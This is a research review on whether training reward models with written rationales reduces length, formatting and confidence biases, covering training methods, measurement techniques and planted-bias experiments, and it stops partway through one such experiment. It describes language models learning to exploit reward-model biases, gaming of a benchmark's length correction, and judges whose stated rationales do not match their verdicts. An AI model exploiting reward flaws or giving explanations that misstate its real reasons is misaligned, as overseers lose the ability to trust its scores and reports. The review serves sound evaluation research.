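# Whether training with explanations reduces length and style biases in reward models

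## Reward models, their surface biases and the ways explanations enter training

A reward model is trained on human or machine preferences to judge how good an answer is. Developers use reward models because people cannot grade every answer a language model produces in training. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers train a reward model on those comparisons, then use it to score the language model's answers to new prompts. The language model learns to produce answers that score highly, so if the reward model overrates long answers, the language model becomes long-winded.

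Many reward models overrate answers that are long, use bullet points or sound confident. One proposed remedy is to train the reward model on rationales, which are written explanations of why one answer is better than another, as well as on the verdicts. If the training data includes the information that answer A won because its arithmetic was right, the model should be less likely to learn that A won because it was longer. Whether this happens in practice is an empirical question, and it is hard to test.

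### What a preference label leaves out

The most common kind of reward model is a scalar reward model, which outputs one number per answer and no text. Developers usually give it label-only training: it sees which of two answers people preferred, with no reasons. The standard objective, which Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, also use, comes from a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry. Write $s(y^+)$ for the score of the preferred answer and $s(y^-)$ for the score of the other. The probability that the first beats the second, and the loss that training tries to lower, are

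$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big(s(y^+) - s(y^-)\big), \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y^+) - s(y^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the model scores the preferred answer 1.2 and the other 0.7. The gap is 0.5, the implied probability of a win is about 0.62, and the loss is about 0.47. Widen the gap to 2 and the loss falls to 0.13. Swap the two scores and it rises to 0.97.

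The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Suppose the preferred answer is correct and a hundred words longer than the other, which is wrong. A model that gives half a point for correctness and ignores length produces a gap of 0.5, and so does a model that gives half a point per hundred words and ignores correctness, so both have the same loss. Pairs in which the correct answer is shorter would distinguish the two models. Where such pairs are scarce, training will probably produce a mixture of the two, and the mixture may well lean towards length, because a network can detect the length of a text much more easily than it can check a proof.

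Testing on held-out pairs may not expose the problem, because pairs from the same source tend to contain the same coincidence. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports that on three benchmark tasks, even with large amounts of preference data, the learned rewards had high test accuracy but still produced poor behaviour once an agent optimised them. In language data, the direction of the coincidence can also vary between pairs. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, observe that people may prefer a longer answer in one pair because it is comprehensive and a shorter one in the next because it is concise. The preference labels alone do not include these reasons, so a model trained only on the labels has to infer them.

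### Length, formatting and confidence

Length bias means favouring an answer for being longer when the extra text adds no quality. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, illustrate it with a question about the health benefits of exercise. The plain answer says in one short sentence that exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The padded answer makes the same points by way of "cardiovascular system functionality" and "muscular fortification". (It also slips in a detail or two, about thirty-minute sessions and cortisol, a sign of how hard it is to add words and nothing else.)

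Style bias means favouring an answer for its formatting, confident tone or similar surface features, regardless of its quality. A reward model with a formatting bias might score "1) Better heart health, 2) Stronger bones, 3) Mood elevation" above a sentence that lists the same three benefits. One with a confidence bias might score "The answer is Sydney" above "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Sydney" for a question about Australia's capital. Both answers are wrong, but the second at least expresses doubt.

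The best-known evidence on length comes from a 2023 study in which Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets with proximal policy optimization, then the standard algorithm. They then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that depends only on the number of tokens and peaks at a target length. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of long answers to open questions, simulated annotators preferred the normally trained model to its starting point 58% of the time, compared with 56% for the model trained on length alone. On the other two datasets, the length-trained model scored one percentage point higher than the normally trained one.

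The simulated annotators are themselves language models and may also favor longer answers, but this would not fully explain the length-trained model's 56% win rate. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model on WebGPT, the results were longer than the length-trained model's (141 tokens on average against 118) but won only 48% of comparisons. So training on length also changed the answers in other ways. To examine the reward itself more directly, they sorted answers into bins of similar length and measured how much of the gain in reward remained within bins, which was 2% on WebGPT.

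To isolate the effect of single features, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite an answer to amplify one feature, then rewrite the result back, so that both answers in each pair had been rewritten. The models they tested, which included reward models and language models acting as judges, preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time and the verbose version 60.1% of the time. Such preferences are not necessarily biases, and distinguishing the two takes careful measurement. Human annotators who compared the same pairs also liked structure, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the structure pairs, the lowest rate among the five features studied. They disagreed more often on verbosity, even though the models' preference for it was weaker.

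Some newer reward models are biased against length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics questions, each with a concise correct answer, a padded correct answer and a wrong answer. An older model favoured padding. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data against verbosity, penalised padding to the point of ranking concise wrong answers above long correct ones.

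Reward models can also favor answers that express confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, appended a high confidence score to one copy of an answer and a low score to another. The reward models they tested consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, whether the answer was good or bad. Fein and colleagues tested ordinary wording instead of scores. All five of their reward models preferred an unhedged wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge in front of it. When the hedge was in front of the right answer, accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

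*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports the scores that an open-source reward model gave to different openings of an answer about a country's capital. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones ("I'm certain it's...") 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. Because emphatic openings scored lower than plain ones, the pattern looks more like a penalty on doubt than a reward for certainty, and "confidence bias" may be slightly the wrong name for it.

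### Where the biases come from

Much of the bias comes from the preference data, often from small imbalances. In the three datasets of Singhal and colleagues, a rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the label 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time. That is not much above chance, yet the scores of the resulting reward models correlated with length at between 0.55 and 0.72. How the models learned during training probably explains this. They never became confident on most pairs, and the pairs on which they did were largely those where the longer answer won. Their confident mistakes came overwhelmingly from favoring the longer answer.

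Formatting bias also begins in the training data. In the data behind the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had structure. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *From Lists to Emojis* because they altered the data. After they removed every training pair that contained a list, the reward model they trained was close to indifferent, choosing the version with a list 51% of the time. When they then added pairs in which the list always won, amounting to 0.7% of the data, the rate rose to 77.5%.

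Different training data can apparently reverse a bias about hedging. Human annotators in the datasets that *Relying on the Unreliable* examined were slightly against hedges, which appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds the opposite in a dataset rated by the model GPT-4V. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. A reward model can learn this preference for hedging. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), one reward model trained on pairs whose chosen answers happened to hedge more, and the correlation between its preferences and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26.

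Reward models can also favour features that nobody thought to look for. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) traces a fashion for the phrase "rather than" in research papers. People who rate answers favour the phrase, and all four reward models in the study scored a sentence higher with its "rather than" clause than without it.

But some of the bias remains after changes to the data. When Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing bold text, the reward model still preferred bold text 57.5% of the time. When Singhal and colleagues balanced one dataset so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The remaining bias may come from the base model, or length may be a proxy for something else that the balancing didn't change.

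### Three ways to train on explanations

Rationale supervision is any training in which rationales, as well as preference labels, shape the reward model. Its three main forms act on the model at different points.

#### An added loss for predicting the rationale

Just and colleagues keep the preference loss as it is and add a term. They work with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model; the "score" of an answer is then a function of how much more probable the answer has become since training began. Their loss for one pair is, in simplified notation,

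$$-\log \sigma(\text{score gap}) \; - \; \gamma \log \pi(\text{rationale} \mid \text{prompt},\, y^+ \succ y^-)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to the rationale and $\gamma$ sets how much the rationale counts. The case for it runs through shared weights. To predict the sentence "the second answer drops a minus sign", a network needs internal features that detect dropped minus signs, and once these exist the preference term can draw on them as well.

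The formula also shows how this could fail. Just and colleagues derive it by splitting the joint probability of a preference and its rationale into the probability of the preference and the probability of the rationale given the preference. The first factor gives the original label-only loss term, which the model can still lower just as well by relying on length. For the second, the model is given the winner and learns to explain why it won. Nothing in the loss forces the explanation and the score to agree, so a model could cite correctness in its explanations while still scoring answers by length. The rationales are also post-hoc, since the off-the-shelf language model that wrote them already knew which answer had won. It can easily justify a win by calling the answer "more comprehensive", in which case the added term teaches the reward model the bias it was meant to remove.

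#### A rationale written before the verdict

In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) built Con-J, a reward model that is a generative judge, meaning a language model that gives its verdict as text. For each pair of answers, they sampled several judgments from a language model, each with a rationale followed by a verdict. They then used DPO to make the judgments whose verdict matched the human label more probable and the others less probable. This trains the rationale and the verdict together, as one piece of text.

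They give two reasons why this should resist bias. The first is that the model learns to predict rationales as well as verdicts, and the rationales are less affected by the bias in the labels, so training on them should limit how much of that bias the model picks up. The second, which doesn't depend on rationales, is that a scalar reward model needs a new output layer that starts from random values, while a judge still generates text as it did in pre-training and so keeps more of what it learned there about good answers.

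The first argument assumes what it needs to show. The sorting step checks only the verdict, so a rationale that praises length and arrives at the right answer is sorted as good. Some of the rationales are also post-hoc, since Ye and colleagues sometimes tell the model which answer is better and have it write a judgment to fit. They found that as training improved Con-J's verdicts, its rationales matched those verdicts less well. In one of their examples, soldiers must lay a 2,000-metre line and have averaged 350 metres a day for three days. One answer says they need to lay 700 metres on each of the two remaining days, and the other says 475. Con-J correctly picked 475, but its rationale called the wrong answer "straightforward and accurate" and the right one "slightly simplified", so the rationale did not describe what decided the verdict.

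#### A reward for giving the reasons humans gave

The newest form is meant to close that gap by checking the reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a judge list its reasons and then give a verdict. Another language model matches these reasons to those written by human annotators, using each reason at most once. The training reward is the match score multiplied by 1 if the verdict is correct or 0 if it is wrong.

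One example is a request for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. Human experts preferred response B and made four points about the pair, including that A left out the game's name and exceeded the character limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but cited its emoji and its "Under 100 Characters" label. Neither reason matched the experts' points. The larger model o3 counted the characters, noticed the missing name and matched three of the four points. Training on verdicts alone would reward the two judgments equally. Under the product rule, o3-mini's judgment receives a reward of 0, and o3's receives 0.75 if its three matching reasons come first in its list.

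In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that 20–30% of correct verdicts from leading judges come with flawed critiques. They attribute this to the small number of possible verdicts. A judge choosing between two answers can guess correctly half the time, whereas a wrong method rarely gives the right number in a mathematics problem.

The reference reasons are the weak point. An annotator who prefers an answer for its tidy layout may sincerely write that it was "clearer", and the judge is then rewarded for agreeing. Human reasons are also expensive to collect, so researchers look for substitutes. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a large teacher model to list the differences between two answers and mark each as material or immaterial. Length and decorative formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for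 them. This may well work, but it trains the judge on an explicit rule against surface features, which goes well beyond training on explanations. A judge can also exploit the matching step by listing as many reasons as it can, since some will match the reference reasons by luck. Chen and colleagues cut off long lists to limit this.

### What else changes when explanations are added

Experiments that add explanations and find less bias have often also changed the base model, the training data, the output format, or whether the model reasons when judging.

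Most tables that rank reward models include models built on different base models. The 8-billion-parameter judge from Chen and colleagues averages 81.1% accuracy over two standard benchmarks, compared with 79.1% for the best scalar reward model in their comparison. But their judge is built on Qwen3 and the scalar model on the older Llama 3, so the two-point difference cannot be attributed to explanations.

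Adding rationales changes the training data, and when a much larger model writes them, its knowledge enters the data too. Filtering also changes the data. Chen and colleagues drop every pair on which the teacher's verdict disagrees with the human label, and these may include many of the pairs where a surface feature decided the label. A label-only model trained on the remaining pairs might also have become less biased.

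Ye and colleagues trained Con-J and a scalar reward model from the same base model on the same preference data, but the scalar model outputs a number and Con-J outputs text. Their second argument implies that Con-J should resist bias better even without writing a rationale, so they also trained a version that gives only its verdict.

Reasoning at judging time is the hardest of the four to separate out, because a judge that writes before it decides can check a sum or count characters, which could help even if its training never included explanations of preferences. A fair test must compare two judges that both reason before the verdict and differ only in what their training rewarded. Wang and colleagues come close to this design in their natural-language-feedback experiments. They train the same base models on the same pairs, with and without a reward for matching human critiques, and the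 models write critiques in both cases.

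## How to measure length and style bias when quality also varies

Longer answers are sometimes better, since a worked solution usually helps more than a bare number and some prompts ask for detail. When a reward model scores longer answers higher, it may be responding to length itself, to useful content that takes up space, or to both. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, designed a training method that pushes the correlation between reward and length towards zero, but they leave open whether zero is the right target, since people often have good reasons to prefer a thorough explanation.

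A raw correlation between reward and length is therefore weak evidence for or against bias. In *PIKA* (2025), the two correlated at 0.31 across 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each, and the highest-scoring answer was also the longest for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. *PIKA* treats this as a sign that length is not the main influence on the scores. But an unbiased reward model could produce the same figures if the longer answers were better, and a biased one could produce them if the longer answers were worse. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test set of long answers, the rejected answers are more often short. They also come mostly from smaller models, while many of the preferred ones come from large commercial models, so the difference in length may reflect a difference in ability.

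Pooling prompts can also make reward correlate with length even if length doesn't affect how the model compares answers to the same prompt, which is the only comparison used in preference training. For example, a reward model might give high scores to every answer to an essay prompt and low scores to every answer to a trivia question. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids this by sampling 50 answers to each prompt, ranking them by reward and comparing the average length at each rank. This removes differences between prompts, but the longer of two answers to the same prompt may still be the better one.

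### Pairs of equal quality

A simple control is to compare only pairs of equally good answers. A reward model that ignores length should score the longer answer higher in about half the pairs, and the difference in score should not correlate with the difference in length.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave a score of 4.47 to a one-sentence answer that wrongly said "entanglement" instead of "superposition". Correcting the word raised the score to only 4.48, while keeping the mistake and adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" raised it to 4.66. The empty clause therefore raised the score about 19 times as much as the correction did.

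Pairs like this rarely occur naturally because content and length tend to vary together. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) generate them in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*. In some of their pairs, the answers have the same meaning but different lengths. In others, the answers differ in content but have similar lengths, meaning both fall in the same one of five length bins.

The alternative is to keep only the pairs in existing data that already match, which discards most of the data. *reWordBench* (2025) compares answers obtained with two reward models and keeps only pairs whose lengths differ by at most three tokens. This left 100 to 250 pairs per setting, and the newer reward model's answers won 58%, 57% and 52% of the time. With so few pairs, the 52% result can't be distinguished from a tie.

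Someone also has to decide which answers are equally good. If the annotators prefer longer answers, the longer answer will tend to be slightly worse in the pairs they rate as ties. A reward model that chooses the longer answer in half of those pairs would look neutral while sharing the annotators' bias.

### Balancing which answer is longer

A test set for length bias can include pairs that differ in quality, as long as length doesn't predict which answer is better. In the test data that Zhao and colleagues used, the better answer is longer in 58% of pairs, so a rule that always picks the longer answer scores about 58%. If the better answer were shorter in half the pairs, the same rule would score 50%.

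Reporting accuracy separately by whether the better answer is longer or shorter is more informative still. An ordinary reward model that Zhao and colleagues built on Qwen2.5-7B was right on 80.7% of pairs in which the better answer was longer and 56.9% of pairs in which it was shorter. Their corrected version scored 73.6% and 65.7%. The ordinary model was slightly ahead on the whole test set, at 70.1% against 69.8%, but behind when the two groups count equally, at 68.8% against 69.7%. With Gemma2-9B as the base, the ordinary model did worse than chance on pairs in which the better answer was shorter, at 47.6%.

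The accuracy gap between the halves is still not a pure measure of bias, because they contain different questions and answers. The longer winners may be much better than the answers they beat, and the shorter winners only slightly better, in which case even an unbiased model would be less accurate on the shorter winners. Some labels may also be wrong. If an annotator chose an answer for its padding, a reward model that correctly picks the other answer is counted as making an error.

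### Removing length with a regression

Regression adjusts for length after the verdicts are in. Its best-known use is in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a language model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The result is a win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ask what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fit the judge's preferences with

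$$P(m \text{ beats } b \text{ on } x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ the baseline and $x$ the instruction. The first term is the general difference in strength between the models. In the second, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length difference, and the fitted number $\phi_{m,b}$ is how strongly length moves the verdict. The $\tanh$ function flattens out, so that a difference of 2,000 words counts for little more than one of 1,000. The third term allows for some instructions being harder than others. To get the length-controlled win rate, they delete the length term and average what remains over the instructions:

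$$\text{win rate}_{LC} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose the model term is −0.2, the length coefficient is 0.8, the tested model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the instruction term is zero. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61. The full formula gives σ(0.41), a win rate of 60%. Removing the length term gives σ(−0.2), or 45%, so the model loses to the baseline after the length correction.

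Dubois and colleagues tested how easily the benchmark could be gamed by telling GPT-4 Turbo either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Its raw win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one, while its length-controlled win rate was 41.9% and 51.6%. Length control also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 models in common, that improvement is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

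The regression does not show why length and winning are correlated. If a model writes long answers only when a question needs them, and wins those comparisons because the answers are better, the length term may absorb some of the difference in quality. The regression may also remove too little of the length effect. Claude 2.1's length-controlled win rate still rose from 18.2% with the concise prompt to 30.3% with the detailed one, either because the detailed answers were better or because some of the length effect remained.

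Dubois and colleagues exposed the same weakness with a deliberate attack. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where the answers were much better than the baseline's and about as long. In the altered data, short answers lose and answers of equal length win, so an unrestricted regression predicts that GPT-4 would do very well if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A mild penalty on the length coefficient, which the final method includes, held it to 12.2%.

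Researchers can apply the same idea to a reward model by fitting its scores as a function of length and subtracting the fitted values. But Zhao and colleagues found that reward rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped. A correction that assumes a straight line at all lengths would therefore penalise very long answers too much.

### RM-Bench's grid of styles

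RM-Bench deliberately controls the length of its answers, unlike the tests described so far. It has 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. In most cases GPT-4o wrote both answers, so a reward model cannot identify the correct one by recognising the stronger writer.

Each answer comes in three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown (headings, bold text and lists). Pairing every version of the correct answer with every version of the incorrect one gives a three-by-three grid of comparisons, from which Liu and colleagues compute three accuracies:

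- Easy accuracy covers the three cells in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
- Normal accuracy covers the three cells in which both answers have the same style.
- Hard accuracy covers the three cells in which the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three kinds of comparison. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average of the nearly 40 models in the study, scored 89.0%, 74.7% and 46.6%. The correct and incorrect content stays roughly the same across the grid, so most of this drop must come from the change in style. On the hard mathematics comparisons, the model was right only 28.4% of the time.

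Some of the apparent bias may come from lost information. GPT-4o wrote the concise versions by summarising the detailed ones, which in chat cut correct answers from an average of 351 tokens to 40. A hard comparison can therefore set one correct sentence against several paragraphs that are mostly right apart from a planted error. The reward model should still choose the correct sentence, but a preference for useful detail may partly explain why it sometimes doesn't. The normal comparisons aren't perfectly matched for length either, since detailed wrong answers in chat average 406 tokens, 55 more than detailed right ones.

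### Rewriting one feature and holding the content fixed

The strongest control is to change a single feature of an answer and measure how the reward changes. If the rewrite changed nothing else, any difference in reward would be the effect of that feature, but in practice a language model that edits one feature also tidies others.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) built a test with a known answer. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change the opening letter and nothing else. GPT-4o fixed the typos as well. In one case the reward rose from −7.6 for the original to −5.6 for the rewrite, as if starting with a vowel lowered the reward by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the rewrite to begin with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites were free of typos, so comparing them gave the correct effect of zero.

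Bharadwaj and colleagues used this double rewriting to compare verbose and structured answers. For a long answer, the estimated effect of length is the reward of the version made short and then long again, minus the reward of the short version. For a short answer, it is the reward of the lengthened version minus the reward of the version made long and then short again. The average of these estimates over all answers is the effect of length on the reward.

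With this method, Reber and colleagues found much smaller length effects in several leading reward models than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested. They conclude that length bias may be largely an artefact of the plain comparison. That probably goes too far as a general claim, because many reward models do poorly on RM-Bench's hard comparisons. But it fits the modest preference for verbose rewrites that Bharadwaj and colleagues found.

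The method assumes that the unwanted edits are the same in both directions. This is plausible for typos but more doubtful for length, because a model drops details when it shortens a text and has to invent some when it lengthens one. Even with a clean estimate of the effect, someone still has to judge whether the extra words deserved a higher score.

### The bias sensitivity rate

An effect on the reward matters most when it changes which answer wins. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measure this with the bias sensitivity rate (BSR). It is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong once a surface feature is added to the worse answer or removed from the better one:

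$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{pairs judged correctly before the change and wrongly after it}}{\text{pairs judged correctly before the change}}$$

If a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right, and padding the worse answers flips 20 of those 80 verdicts, the BSR is 20/80, or 25%. The calculation leaves out the 20 pairs the judge got wrong before padding, because padding cannot have caused those mistakes. Zhou and colleagues want to separate bias from lack of ability, such as being unable to do the arithmetic in a question.

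The BSR is misleading on its own because it leaves out the original mistakes. Suppose a second judge gets only 50 of the 100 pairs right, and padding flips 5 of them. Its BSR is 10%, which looks far better than the first judge's 25%. But it keeps only 45 correct verdicts after padding, while the first judge keeps 60. A judge that always picks the answer in the same position has a BSR of zero for length, though it is useless. The BSR should therefore be reported with the accuracy on unmodified pairs.

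Flips from wrong to right matter too, because an unstable judge will change some verdicts after any rewrite, and those changes count towards its BSR even if padding has no systematic effect. Across all the features that Zhou and colleagues tested, one recent reward model had a BSR of 11.4%, but its accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points because 243 flips from wrong to right offset most of its 288 flips from right to wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo had 1,087 flips from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell by 21.5 points. Most of GPT-3.5's flips reflect a systematic bias, whereas many of the reward model's may be noise.

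### Testing in both directions

A test that pads only the worse answers cannot detect a judge's bias against longer answers. A judge that always picks the shorter answer would have a BSR of 0% for length. A capable judge with a moderate bias against longer answers would look even better, since it would combine a low BSR with good accuracy.

The remedy is to run the test again with the padding on the better answer. Suppose a judge initially gets 80 verdicts right. If padding the worse answer makes 20 of them wrong and padding the better answer makes 2 wrong, the judge favours length. If the numbers are reversed, it punishes length, but the usual test, which pads only the worse answer, would have given it a BSR of 2.5%. Similar numbers in both cases suggest that the judge is unstable or the rewriting was careless.

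Using a two-sided test, Fein and colleagues found that newer reward models penalise length. The correct answers in the test averaged 171 words when concise and 477 when padded. They expect an unbiased model to prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct one is concise or padded, so the sign of any difference shows the direction of the bias.

RM-Bench's easy and hard accuracies also form a two-sided test if both are reported. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) applied two length corrections to FsfairX, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. One subtracts a fixed amount per character from the reward score. The other subtracts a length effect estimated by local regression.

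| FsfairX | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Local regression on length | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

The regression raised hard accuracy by 30 points but lowered easy accuracy by 29, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. Hard accuracy alone would therefore be misleading, because the correction replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones. The fixed penalty raised hard accuracy by less, but it narrowed the gap between easy and hard accuracy without reversing it.

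The direction of a bias can also depend on the test set. Shinoda and colleagues found that on RewardBench, an older benchmark of answer pairs, FsfairX was still more accurate after the same regression when the winning answer was longer (93.5%) than when it was shorter (86.0%). Two-sided results from one benchmark therefore may not carry over to another.

Many tests still use only pairs in which style conflicts with the human preference. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on such pairs, taken from real user votes, and found accuracies between 20.3% and 50.7%. Scores that low are good evidence that a model favours style. A high score would not be evidence of neutrality, because a model that penalised style would also score high.

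Overcorrecting for length bias causes errors when the user wants a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments by Bu and colleagues with two remedies, one that balances the training data by length and one that splits the reward into a length part and a quality part. Both lowered the correlation between reward and length, but also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which annotators favoured the longer answer.

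### What the length of a trained model's answers shows

Many experiments test the reward model only indirectly, by training a language model with it and reporting the average length of the answers. Users notice this length, but it depends on the starting model, the prompts and the training method as well as the reward model.

Zhao and colleagues used the same reward models in two ways. In best-of-eight selection, a language model writes eight answers and the reward model picks one. In DPO training, the reward model relabels 8,000 existing pairs of answers, and a language model trains on them. With Qwen2.5-7B, a reward model called ODIN, which scores length and quality separately, gave the shortest answers under best-of-eight, at 115 tokens against 148 for the uncorrected reward model. Under DPO, ODIN's answers averaged 244 tokens, close to the uncorrected model's 254, while Zhao and colleagues'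 own reward model gave the shortest, at 174. A reward model's bias can differ between the two methods because best-of-eight depends on which of eight new answers scores highest, while DPO depends on which answer scores higher in each existing pair.

Shorter answers don't show that the reward is neutral, either. Shinoda and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose answers averaged 1,968 characters, on preferences from a small reward model called GRM, and the average rose to 2,193. When they added a fixed length penalty to GRM, the average fell to 1,571, well below the original. The length-controlled win rate improved from 37.5% to 44.5%, but the raw win rate dropped from 47.5% to 40.2%, and the score on another benchmark, MT-Bench, fell from 7.45 to 7.29. We can't tell from the average length whether the original answers were too long and the penalty removed the excess, or whether it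 rewarded brevity for its own sake.

A correction may have worked even if answers stay long. Shinoda and colleagues also suppressed the neurons in GRM whose activity tracked length and four other surface features. The trained model's answers stayed about as long, at 2,201 characters, but its length-controlled win rate rose to 41.9%.

If two training runs differ only in the reward model, a difference in answer length shows that the rewards differ in some way that affects length, but not which reward is closer to neutral. Direct tests of the reward model may be a better guide to how style will affect the trained model. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models trained on different preference datasets and found that those with higher hard accuracy in chat produced language models whose benchmark performance depended less on style. Four models are too few to establish a general rule.

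## Experiments that plant a bias in the training data

Bias is much easier to measure when experimenters create it themselves. They take preference pairs in which they know why one answer is better, add an irrelevant surface feature to the better answers, and train a reward model on the result. They then test the model on pairs in which the feature is absent or belongs to the worse answer. Experimenters know how strong a planted bias is, and any effect it has on the model's judgments is unwanted. If a reward model trained with rationales relies on the feature less than one trained on the same pairs without rationales, the rationales, or something that came with them, reduced the bias.

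The fullest experiment of this kind on text, from 2024, uses Con-J, the generative judge that writes a rationale before its verdict. *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a breakdown by answer length that changes how the main result looks.

### How Con-J learns from its own judgments

Con-J starts as Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. It writes eight judgments for each pair of answers. Ye and colleagues then match judgments that agree with the human label to judgments that give the wrong verdict or no verdict, to form up to four pairs of judgments.

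Often all eight verdicts agree, so there are no opposing verdicts to pair. Ye and colleagues therefore add two hinted judgments for every pair of answers. They prompt the model once with the claim that the preferred answer is better and once with the claim that the rejected answer is better, asking for a rationale each time. Without these hints, Con-J's accuracy drops from 85.0% to 77.4% on mathematics and from 72.4% to 61.3% on creative writing.

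Training uses DPO on judgments instead of answers. Write $j^+$ for the judgment with the right verdict and $j^-$ for the other. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\eta \log \frac{\pi(j^+)}{\pi_0(j^+)} - \eta \log \frac{\pi(j^-)}{\pi_0(j^-)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_0$ the probability under the untrained model, and $\eta$ a scaling constant. The loss falls as the right judgment becomes more probable relative to the wrong one. A second term rewards plain imitation of right judgments, but its weight is only one millionth. Imitation alone achieved very little: a version trained that way scored 64.2% on mathematics, against 63.4% for the untrained model.

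The experiment compares three reward models built from the same base: a scalar reward model, Con-J, and a verdict-only Con-J, which Ye and colleagues trained and ran with a prompt that forbids any explanation. After training on ordinary data, the three score almost the same on mathematics (84.8%, 85.0% and 84.1%), so a large difference after training on biased data can't come from a difference in general ability.

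### Padding and restyling the correct answers

Ye and colleagues used pairs of answers to mathematics problems in which the preferred answer is correct and the rejected one is wrong. They had GPT-4o change the surface features of the answers in a fraction γ of the training pairs.

For the verbosity bias, GPT-4o summarised the key points of the correct answer in a numbered list, which was added to the end of that answer. For example, a solution for the height of a box would end with a list repeating the formula, the substitution and the result. The summary adds both length and a list, so a reward model could learn to reward either. For the format bias, GPT-4o rewrote the correct answer in everyday language and the wrong answer in precise mathematical language, with instructions to keep the meaning and length the same.

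One test set reverses the pattern, so the wrong answers have the summary or the everyday wording. The other is the original test set. When γ was 1, meaning every training pair had the planted feature, all three reward models chose correctly on more than 99% of their training pairs. Their accuracy on mathematics without a planted feature is far lower, so all three had probably learned the feature, unless they had memorised the pairs.

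### What happened on the reversed and unmodified tests

On the reversed test, Con-J beat the scalar model after training on biased data. The verdict-only version did significantly worse than the full Con-J once γ passed 0.2 for format bias and 0.33 for verbosity bias. On the unmodified test, the two versions of Con-J had similar overall accuracy at every level of bias.

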